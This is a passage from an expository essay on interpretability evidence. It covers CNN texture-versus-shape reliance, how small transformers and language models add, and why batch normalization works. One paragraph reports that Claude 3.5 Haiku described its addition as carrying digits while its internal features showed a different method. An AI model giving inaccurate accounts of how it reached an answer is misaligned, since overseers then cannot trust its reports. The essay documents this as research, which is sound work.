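Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the design of the experiment.

- Style transfer mixes cues. It carries over colours and fragments of outline along with the texture, so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to small pieces of chair.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object, while the shape occurs only once. CNNs pool evidence across positions, which gives the texture an advantage that has nothing to do with preference.
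- The answer icons were silhouettes, which may have nudged people towards shape.

Control experiments from 2018 bear on two of these points. When Geirhos and colleagues filled an object's silhouette with another object's texture and left the background white, the CNNs' preference for texture was weaker, as expected if the objection about the background is right. They also told one group of people to ignore shape and report the texture, but this group still showed a substantial shape bias. The group used the same icons, which may have influenced their answers, but icons alone seem unlikely to override an explicit instruction. A simpler possibility is that people could not make out the textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the cues and found poor agreement on the textures (0.29, where 1 is perfect) compared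 with the shapes (0.73).

Burgert and colleagues proposed suppressing one cue in ordinary photographs and measuring how much accuracy remains. They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which left large parts of the object intact. A 6×6 grid broke up those parts too, disrupting local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from a list of words instead of icons, with an extra button for "not clear".

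The table gives the share of original accuracy that each observer kept. ConvNeXt and ConvNeXtV2 are more recent CNNs, and MobileNetV3 is a small CNN.

| Observer | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
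| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

The exact figures depend on some debatable choices. A network's answer counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above one half, a condition that people did not have to meet. When Burgert and colleagues simply took each network's top answer, the scores without local shape rose to 36% for the basic ResNet-50, 67% for the modern one and 75% for ConvNeXtV2, which is practically the human result. (Their appendix presents the same numbers as plain accuracies. If that is the right reading, the basic ResNet-50's 28% becomes 29%, which changes nothing.)

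Shuffling also creates seams between the pieces. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the seams of an 8×8 grid onto unshuffled pictures. The basic ResNet-50 fell to 54% with the seams alone and to 7% with shuffling. The seams therefore do a lot of damage, though less than the loss of local structure.

### Preference and reliance

The two experiments measure different things, and a single network can give both results. For example, suppose a network adds 4 points to a class for matching texture and 3 for matching shape, and the best wrong class scores 2 on any ordinary photograph, with or without its texture. An ordinary cat scores 7. Without its texture it scores 3, which still beats 2, so the network loses no accuracy. But if the cat has an elephant's skin, "elephant" scores 4 and "cat" scores only 3. This network follows texture whenever texture and shape conflict, even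 though it can classify ordinary photographs without texture.

Hermann and colleagues found evidence that real networks carry information they do not use to classify images. They froze a trained AlexNet and fitted a linear classifier to the activity in its convolutional layers. The classifier identified the shape in 77.9% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 65.6%, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. Shape was harder to decode from the layers after these, so the later layers discard some of the shape information.

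Standard ImageNet CNNs do choose texture much more often than people do on these pictures, and Hermann and colleagues reproduced this result in many networks. But the result does not show how CNNs recognise ordinary photographs, or that the bias is built into the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues had already rejected the idea of a built-in bias, so on this point Burgert and colleagues were correcting a common reading of the 2018 paper more than the paper itself.

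Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues allowed a texture to contain small shapes, such as the bottles in a crowd of bottles, while Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of one bottle as local shape. Both accounts are compatible with a network that adds up evidence from small patches. The pieces of a 6×6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, and only about 2% of the possible 33-pixel windows in a picture fit inside one piece. Shuffling at this scale would therefore disrupt a BagNet-33 as well, even though a BagNet does not use the arrangement of its patches.

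### Replies from 2026

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, question the comparison between shuffling and smoothing. A drop in accuracy depends on how much a network relies on a cue and also on how much useful information the alteration destroys, and shuffling 36 pieces may simply do more damage than a mild filter. They estimate the damage from J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, in a fixed space of handcrafted image features:

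damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(clean pictures)

When blurring and warping damaged the images equally, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping that distorted shapes. On this evidence, CNNs rely more on texture than on shape after all.

The criticism is sound, but the new result does not settle the question. Jiang and colleagues replaced shuffling with smooth warping and the edge-preserving filter with Gaussian blur. Even at the settings they fixed before matching the damage, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping, so the new alterations could explain much of the reversal. Gaussian blur also harms shape, scoring 0.66 on Burgert and colleagues' measure of how well edges survive, compared with 0.80 for the edge-preserving filter. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the alterations and on the features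 used to estimate damage.

Kim and colleagues came closer to the opposite conclusion. Their benchmark presents shape and texture in separate, cleaner pictures and scores a network by how highly it ranks the right answer among all its classes. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost even, compared with 0.77 on the old conflict pictures. The balance partly reflects their choice of ten categories with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures.

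Some designers still work from the 2018 explanation. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) describes a network with a component that penalises texture. On conflict pictures, this network gave the texture answer 30% of the time, compared with 55% for a ResNet-50, and the correct shape answer 30% of the time, compared with 19%. An ordinary pretrained vision transformer named the shape in 34% of cases.

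### Comparing strategies through errors

Error consistency, the measure κ of whether two systems fail on the same pictures, offers a way to compare strategies without first agreeing on what counts as texture. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a concrete meaning. Suppose two classifiers are equally accurate, and the second copies the first's result with probability p and otherwise answers independently. If c is the agreement expected by chance, they agree on a share p + (1 − p)c of the pictures, and so

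κ = (p + (1 − p)c − c) / (1 − c) = p

A κ of 0.6 is thus what one would see if one classifier copied 60% of the other's results.

In their 2020 paper on the measure, Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a network with an architecture modelled on the primate visual system, including connections that feed activity back into earlier stages of processing. On the conflict pictures, its κ with people was 0.07, the same as ResNet-50's and far below the 0.33 between pairs of people. Despite the large difference in architecture, CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had almost the same pattern of errors. The κ between them was 0.71, above the average of 0.62 for pairs of CNNs.

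These comparisons are easiest to interpret when accuracies match. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% and CNNs 54%. Two observers with those accuracies can agree on at most 79% of the pictures, and would agree on 52% by chance, so κ cannot exceed (0.79 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.56 even if every human error is also a network error. Estimates of κ are also noisy when the sample is small. Klein and colleagues calculate that the 95% confidence interval is still about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures, and they recommend at least 1,000. When they reanalysed a comparison of 52 networks with people, the gap between people and machines remained, but many of the differences between networks did not.

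Error consistency gives a designer no description of the strategies it compares, and therefore little idea of what to change.

### One architecture, two strategies

The two ResNet-50s that Burgert and colleagues compared have the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy on the unaltered test photographs, 95% with basic training and 93% with the modern recipe. Without local shape, the basic version kept 28% of its accuracy and the modern one kept 62%. Basic training made 100 passes through ImageNet and varied the pictures only by random cropping and mirroring. The modern recipe uses 600 passes and varies the pictures much more, for example by blending two of them, pasting a rectangle from one into another, or erasing a rectangle.

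Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that pasted and erased rectangles resemble the effects of shuffling, so the modern network may just have had practice with such damage. In their control experiment, the seams of an 8×8 grid alone reduced both networks to about the same level, 54% and 55%, but real shuffling reduced the basic one to 7% and the modern one to 34%. Familiarity with seams therefore cannot explain the whole difference. The modern network copes better with displaced fragments, which is a change of strategy, though perhaps a narrower one than a general move towards human-like vision.

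A newer architecture added little. ConvNeXt, trained with a similarly elaborate recipe, kept 61%, and ConvNeXtV2's 65% may be partly due to the larger image collection it was first trained on. Architecture still matters to some extent, since MobileNetV3 kept only 22% despite training for 600 passes on heavily varied pictures. Hermann and colleagues had found a similar pattern on the conflict pictures. Replacing convolution with a local form of attention only changed the shape share from 23% to 20%. Adding colour distortion, blur and noise, cropping less and training longer raised it from 19.5% to 62.2%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

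This weakens premise 3, the claim that designers who do not know a network's strategy cannot tell which change would improve it. The modern recipe dates from 2021, four years before Burgert and colleagues identified the reliance on local shape, and it raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy to 80.4%, compared with 74.2% for their basic version. The premise is also weaker as a claim about architecture, because a strategy belongs to a trained network, and discovering it does not reveal whether the architecture, the images or the training procedure is responsible. A designer who blamed convolution for the texture bias, for example, would have changed a part that did not cause it.

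Wrong explanations can mislead designers, but they can also lead to improvements. Training on stylised pictures made ResNet-50 more robust, which Geirhos and colleagues credited to its greater use of shape. Burgert and colleagues cite later research suggesting that stylisation may help for reasons unrelated to shape. If so, the method worked but the explanation for it was wrong. The preference score is also an unreliable guide. Kim and colleagues found that among ResNet-50s trained differently, the more accurate ones leaned towards texture on the conflict pictures, while among different architectures trained the same way, the more accurate ones leaned towards shape. A designer using the score to decide which cue to encourage would draw opposite conclusions from the two comparisons.

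## Addition: perfect scores from different algorithms

Researchers still disagree about texture and shape partly because nobody can write down the correct procedure for recognising a cat. Arithmetic, by contrast, has known answers and known procedures, and a small network can learn to answer every possible question correctly. If two such networks work differently, researchers cannot tell from their accuracy.

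The simplest case is modular addition, in which numbers return to zero when they reach a limit p, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 12, for example, 8 + 7 = 3.

### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward layer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest. The network soon got all the training questions right but did badly on the others, until test accuracy rose to almost 100% after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

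From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30° further round, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, roughly (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−0.87, −0.5) for 7. If a and b now stand for the two angles, school trigonometry gives

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

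sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 8 and 7, the first line comes to 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second to 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The angle with cosine 0 and sine 1 is 90°, which is 3 o'clock. Wrapping around needs no extra step, because 450° and 90° are the same direction.

The network then gives each candidate answer c a logit of cos(a + b − c). The right answer, 3, gets cos 0° = 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 get 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

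If the 113 numbers were arranged in order around one circle, the right answer would score only 0.0015 higher than its neighbours. The network therefore uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps apart. If all five circles have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and each of its neighbours scores about −2.

Regular waves in the weights would be weak evidence on their own, since a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Nanda and colleagues therefore tested their account by making some changes to the network that should be harmless if it was right, and others that should be harmful. The feed-forward layer has 512 neurons, each of which computes one intermediate number. When the researchers replaced 433 of these neurons with formulas built from sines and cosines, the loss rose by 3% and accuracy did not change. According to their account,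 the output depends on only ten combinations of neurons, a cosine and a sine for each circle. When they kept only these ten, the loss halved. When they removed the ten and kept everything else, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

This meets the narrow definition of mechanistic understanding very well, because the account predicted what would happen when parts of the network changed. It also showed that the network was building the general method well before its test score improved. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, test loss hardly moved, but the loss calculated from the five circles alone was already falling. Accuracy jumped only later, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, still describes grokking as the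 setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely.

The work took a lot of manual effort for one tiny network, as Nanda and colleagues acknowledge.

### The pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that similar networks can add in another way. They trained networks to add modulo 59, and compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with a version whose attention weights were fixed so that it always summed the information from the two positions in the same way. Both learned to place the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy. The ordinary transformer used the method above, which they call the clock algorithm, while the one with fixed attention used a different method, the pizza algorithm.

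The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On the 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°, so their midpoint lies in the direction 225°. The midpoint of 1 and 2 lies at 45°, exactly opposite. All pairs that add up to 3 on the clock have their midpoints on this line through the centre, and each other sum has its own line. The network only needs to determine which line the midpoint is on, like finding the right pair of opposite slices in a pizza.

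To do this it has to double the angle t of the midpoint, and a useful approximation is

cos 2t ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|

A feed-forward layer that replaces negative numbers with zero can easily compute absolute values, because |x| is the positive part of x plus the positive part of −x. The clock algorithm has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Ordinary attention can do this because it multiplies the values by weights that depend on the input, while fixed attention can only add.

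If θ is the angle between consecutive numbers on a circle, the logits for answer c are

clock: cos(θ(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| × cos(θ(a + b − c))

Both formulas give their highest value when c is the right answer, but the pizza formula has an additional factor, the distance of the midpoint from the centre. This factor is 0.97 for 8 and 7, but only 0.26 for 11 and 4, which also add up to 3. It is zero for numbers directly opposite each other. For example, 2 and 8 have the same midpoint as 3 and 9, the centre of the clock, although their sums are 10 and 12. No two of 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor can still fall to about 0.03, and then a little noise is enough to change the answer.

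Zhong and colleagues tested this prediction by removing all but one circle from the network with fixed attention. Its accuracy dropped to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular differences between a and b, as the formula implies. With three circles, its accuracy recovered to 91.4%, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The ordinary transformer, reduced to the same number of dimensions, still scored 100%. On single circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

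### How the architecture affects the algorithm

Zhong and colleagues then varied the architecture gradually. They replaced the attention weights M with

αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a table of ones. At α = 1 the network has ordinary attention and at α = 0 it has fixed attention. They trained many networks with different values of α and different widths (the length of the vector at each position), and classified them partly by how much the logit of the right answer depends on a − b. The change from pizza to clock was sharp. Networks with weak attention mostly used the pizza algorithm and networks with strong attention mostly used the clock. In wider networks the change came at a higher α, probably because extra width helps the feed-forward layer more than it helps attention.

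All the networks in this comparison answered every validation question correctly, because Zhong and colleagues discarded the minority of runs that did not. This makes them a purer example than the vision networks, where a more varied test could expose a shortcut. The addition task has only 3,481 possible questions, and no selection of them would separate two networks that answer them all correctly. Error consistency cannot separate them either, because there are no errors to compare. The networks do differ in confidence, which accuracy does not measure.

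The architecture influences the algorithm but does not fully determine it. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues obtained a pizza network with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed the study's strict test for circular representations, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers on lines or complicated curves, by methods that remain unexplained. These results fit poorly with *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), which describes circles as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

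*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows that a good fit to the expected waves is not enough to tell the algorithms apart. The clock's set of waves explains 81% of the variation in artificial data generated by the pizza formula, and the pizza's set does equally well on clock data. The dependence on a − b is more informative, and by that measure all the trained networks in the paper were clearly on the clock side.

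One could also call clock and pizza two versions of a single algorithm, since both begin with circles and end with the same cosine. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) locates the difference in the middle step, where the clock adds angles and the pizza adds vectors. That step affects which questions the network answers with a small margin, whether we count the two as one algorithm or not.

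The result means that changing the architecture can alter the computation without changing the score. A designer comparing fixed and ordinary attention on this task would see 100% for both and might reasonably choose the simpler layer. The difference would appear only later, for example if the designer compressed both networks to three circles and one lost nine points of accuracy. Equal benchmark scores therefore don't show that two designs are interchangeable. But knowing the algorithm matters here only if the designer wants more than accuracy on the original task.

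### Many narrow rules

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and nobody can inspect every weight in them, as Nanda and colleagues did for their network. Researchers rely instead on interventions, especially activation patching. They record the activity of part of the model while it answers one question, then insert that activity while it answers another. If the answer changes as they predicted, that part carries the information they attributed to it.

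In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in four open models, including GPT-J and two versions of Llama 3. They used short problems such as 226 − 68, with numbers small enough for the model to read each as a single unit of text. Attention layers copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produced the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the answer.

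Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the logits of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers from 140 to 165. Then 158 is the only number whose logit all three raise, although none of them computes 226 − 68. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither memorise the answers nor follow a general algorithm.

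They tested the idea by disabling neurons. Disabling all the neurons that follow one rule reduced accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on questions where the rule applies, and by less on other questions. They also predicted from each question alone which rules should matter for it, and disabled the neurons that follow those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons that follow other rules. In Pythia, another of the models, disabling 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

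Nikankin and colleagues found that the selected parts of the model account for 96% of its performance, measured by the logit of the right answer on questions the model already gets right. This shows where the arithmetic happens, but not that the rules describe it correctly. The evidence for the rules is that 91% of the most important neurons matched at least one rule, where a match required an overlap of more than 60% between the questions that activated the neuron and those the rule covers. The team did not replace the neurons with the rules and check whether the model could still add, as Nanda and colleagues had done with their formulas.

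### Trigonometry in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied almost the same models but reached a different conclusion. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In 36 + 59, for example, 36 is six tenths of the way round the circle of period 10, and 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which is the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle of period 100, they add up to 95 hundredths of a turn, which indicates the size of the answer.

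To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted the model's activity for the right one. This raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34. Inserting a version of that activity rebuilt from the helix alone raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a general-purpose summary of the same size and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the helix's result does not come from the formula's flexibility.

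Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the steps of the computation. A small number of attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) move the helices for a and b to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark also replaced the inputs of the important neurons with fitted waves, which is a more demanding test of an explanation than disabling neurons. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs, so the explanation is incomplete.

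The researchers believe the layers use the identity for cos(a + b), but they could not isolate this central step in the model either. The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1, the best of the three models at addition, which answered 98% of problems correctly, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J. On multiplication and whole-number division, the helix did worse than the general-purpose summary.

### One path for size and another for the last digit

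In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied one of the company's commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, they trained a second model to imitate Haiku's feed-forward layers with parts that are easier to interpret, called features. The connections between active features suggest how Haiku gets its answer.

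They found two parallel paths for 36 + 59. One estimates the size of the sum, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other looks up the last digits in what amounts to a memorised table, where 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the features active while it produced 95 were the same as before, with no sign of this method. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Asking a model is therefore not a reliable way to learn its algorithm.

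The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count years from 1959, it helps the model predict the year 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

This swap is strong evidence about one feature because it produced a specific new answer rather than just a failure. Lindsey and colleagues do not estimate how much of the model's addition the two paths explain. They report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts it captures a small fraction of the mechanism.

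### Whether the accounts conflict

Some of the disagreement is about vocabulary. A neuron that is active for sums ending in 5 follows a narrow rule, but its activity repeats every ten numbers, so it can also be described as part of a wave with period 10. A neuron that is active for results between 150 and 180 is similar to Claude's path for size. The substantive question is whether such neurons contribute to the answer separately or carry out a trigonometric calculation together.

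The best evidence so far comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), a study whose team includes researchers at Goodfire. They asked Llama 3.1 questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary addition, then converts 14 to February. It does not add modulo 12 as the small transformers do, even though earlier research had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the relevant activity from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model typically answered 14 or, oddly, 114. Across all the month questions, the transfer produced the predicted number in more than 60% of cases and never produced a month.

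They traced the addition to 28 neurons in a single layer. Disabling these reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Disabling all the other feed-forward neurons in that layer, more than 99% of the total, left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, as Nikankin and colleagues would expect, but the outputs of a group add up to an arrow whose angle represents the answer, as in the trigonometric account. The two accounts seem to describe the same kind of mechanism at different levels.

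| Study | Model | Main intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Replace 433 of 512 neurons with formulas | Accuracy unchanged |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Disable the neurons for one rule | 29 points lost, from 95% |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | Replace neuron inputs with fitted waves | About 75% of performance kept |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Swap one last-digit feature for another | 1995 becomes 1998 |
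| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Keep only 28 neurons in one layer | 86% accuracy, from 95% |

The percentages in the table measure different things, so they do not rank the explanations.

Feucht and colleagues also describe part of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find. In Llama's gated feed-forward layers, each neuron multiplies two quantities computed from its input. In month, weekday and clock-time questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one quantity from the starting point and the other from the number to be added. The clock algorithm needs this kind of product. In ordinary sums, though, both quantities depend on both numbers, so the exact calculation is still unclear.

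The agreement may not extend beyond addition. Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the neurons important for each arithmetic operation were unique to that operation, and the helix fits multiplication poorly. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that even the phrase "the addition circuit" is misleading, because it suggests one self-contained mechanism, whereas researchers have found several that interact.

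All of these studies concern answers that a model produces immediately. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studies models that write out their working first. One model got 19% of 100 addition problems right when given the first two thirds of its own working, and 89% when given all of it. The written steps clearly affect the answer, unlike Claude's explanation after the fact. However, some of the gain could come from copying, since the complete working usually ends with the answer. Two attempts to control carrying by changing the model's internal activity did not support a simple account of how the model carries. Such failures are hard to interpret because the information may be present in a form that the intervention missed.

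### Uses for a designer

Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training and architecture, because the models learn their rules early and keep reinforcing them. They did not test such a change. Their analysis of wrong answers shows that the model did not fail for lack of rules, so adding more is not the remedy. The questions it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support.

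Llama 3.1 often fails questions about months when the answer passes the end of the year. When Feucht and colleagues transferred its internal activity on wrongly answered questions into ordinary sums, the correct total appeared in 63% of cases. For "twenty months after October", for example, the model could reach 30 and then fail to convert it to June. More practice at addition would not fix that error, though the score alone might suggest it would. They have not yet worked out how the conversion happens.

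## Normalization layers: a standard part whose explanation failed a test

Almost every modern network contains normalization layers. Engineers choose the calculation these layers perform and can write it in one line, so researchers don't have to work it out from the trained weights, as they do with image classifiers and networks that add. But they have disagreed for a decade about why networks train so much better with these layers.

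### Batch normalization

Networks train on small groups of examples called mini-batches. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed a layer that rescales each unit's values across the mini-batch. If μ is the average of these values and σ² their variance, the layer turns a value x into y in two steps:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, while γ and β are numbers that the network learns for each unit.

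Suppose a unit produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four pictures. The average is 5 and the variance is also 5, so the normalized values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With γ = 2 and β = 1, the layer outputs −1.68, 0.11, 1.89 and 3.68. If the weights before the layer were ten times larger, the unit would produce 20, 40, 60 and 80, but the normalized values would be the same. The network can undo the rescaling if that works best, here by learning γ = √5 and β = 5. After training, the layer uses a fixed average and variance, so the answer for one picture doesn't depend on the others in its batch.

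Ioffe and Szegedy wanted to reduce a problem they called internal covariate shift. Each training step changes all the layers at once, so every layer has to keep adapting as the distribution of its inputs shifts. They worried especially about units whose output levels off for large inputs. If the earlier layers push such a unit into its flat region, its gradient almost vanishes and it learns very slowly. Holding the average and variance of the inputs steady should prevent this.

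Batch normalization allowed one of the best ImageNet classifiers of the time to reach the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. A group of such networks achieved a top-5 error of 4.9% on the validation images, better than human raters. These results are strong evidence that the layer works, but they only weakly support the covariate shift explanation, because the speed-up would look the same if the layer helped for some other reason. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) points out that nobody had rigorously shown that covariate shift was the reason.

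### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, with a talk about the gap between what the field could do and what it understood. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he said (Synced, 2017). Part of the talk covered batch normalization, which engineers used by default without knowing why it worked.

Rahimi and his co-author Benjamin Recht clarified their position a few days later in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). Rahimi had meant to add that batch normalization "works amazingly well in practice", but he panicked on stage and left the sentence out. He and Recht wanted controlled experiments of the kind physicists run, in place of "trying things until they work". They were not asking for slower invention, and more theorems were not their main request.

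Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, thought the comparison with alchemy was insulting and wrong. He argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that useful devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with better mathematical guarantees, even though the networks worked.

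LeCun's examples are good evidence that inventors don't have to wait for a theory. This counts against premise 3, the claim that designers need to know how a network works to improve it. But the examples all concern the first working version of a device, so they don't show whether engineers would have improved the steam engine as quickly without thermodynamics. Rahimi and Recht were asking for more effort at that later stage.

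### The noise test

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues ran the kind of simple experiment that Rahimi and Recht had called for. They trained three versions of a VGG network on CIFAR-10: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with random noise added after each normalization layer. The noise's average and spread changed at every training step, which made the distributions inside the noisy network less stable than those in the network without normalization.

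If batch normalization helped by keeping distributions stable, the noise should have removed the benefit. Instead, the noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the one without it. Adding the same amount of noise to the unnormalized network stopped it from training.

Santurkar and colleagues then measured covariate shift in a way more closely tied to training. For each layer, they calculated

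shift = ‖G − G′‖

where G is the gradient for the layer's weights and G′ is the same gradient after the earlier layers have taken their training step. A large difference means that the layer was adjusting to inputs that had already changed. Batch normalization left this shift about the same or made it worse. The result was especially clear in a 25-layer network without nonlinear steps, which had almost no shift when unnormalized. With batch normalization G and G′ were almost uncorrelated, yet the network trained far better.

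These results are convincing because the 2015 explanation led to two definite predictions and both failed. But they don't rule out a similar explanation, that batch normalization helps by preventing extremely large or small values, because the noise had a fixed scale and the values in the noisy network therefore stayed within a broad range.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss surface smoother. Each step of gradient descent rests on the assumption that the slope will stay roughly the same along the way. One can express how well this assumption holds by the smallest number k for which

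‖∇L(a) − ∇L(b)‖ ≤ k‖a − b‖

for all weights a and b, where L is the loss. With a smaller k, the slope changes more slowly and training can safely take larger steps. When they followed the gradient away from the current weights early in training, the gradient changed almost 100 times less with batch normalization than without it.

This account has been tested less severely than the one it replaced. The proof covers a single normalization layer added to a network, with γ and β held constant. The main experiments used VGG and the linear network, and left out ResNets because the ResNet architecture already provides some of the same benefits. Santurkar and colleagues had changed the stability of distributions by itself to see whether training speed changed too, but they never did the same with smoothness. Other ways of rescaling the values produced similar smoothness and speed, which led them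 to call the success of batch normalization "somewhat serendipitous".

*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* offers a rival explanation, attributing at least part of the benefit to normalization separating the length of a weight vector from its direction, so that training can adjust each independently. When the International Conference on Machine Learning gave Ioffe and Szegedy its Test of Time award in 2025, the award talk discussed later research for and against the various explanations, according to a listener's notes in *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025).

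### From an S-shaped curve to a new layer

Transformers normally use layer normalization. It applies the same formula as batch normalization, but computes the average and variance from the vector at a single position, so the result doesn't depend on other examples. Many language models, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, use a simpler version called RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, first plotted the outputs of several normalization layers against their inputs in three trained transformers, one each for classifying images, generating images and processing speech. The points lay close to a straight line in early layers, but in deeper layers they formed an S-shaped curve very similar to tanh, a function that is almost straight near zero and levels off at −1 and 1.

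The curve is surprising because layer normalization only subtracts and divides. Suppose it receives the vectors (−1, 0, 1) and (−100, 0, 100). It turns both into about (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Each vector gives a straight line on the plot, but the first line is 100 times steeper. When thousands of such lines are plotted together, the small inputs lie mostly on steep lines and the large ones on shallow lines, so the overall curve flattens at both ends. About 99% of the points were in the straight middle part. The extreme values, beyond ±50 in the vision transformer, came from a few entries of the vectors and are related to what other researchers call massive activations.

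Zhu and colleagues guessed that normalization is important because it squashes these extremes. They replaced each normalization layer with a function they called Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

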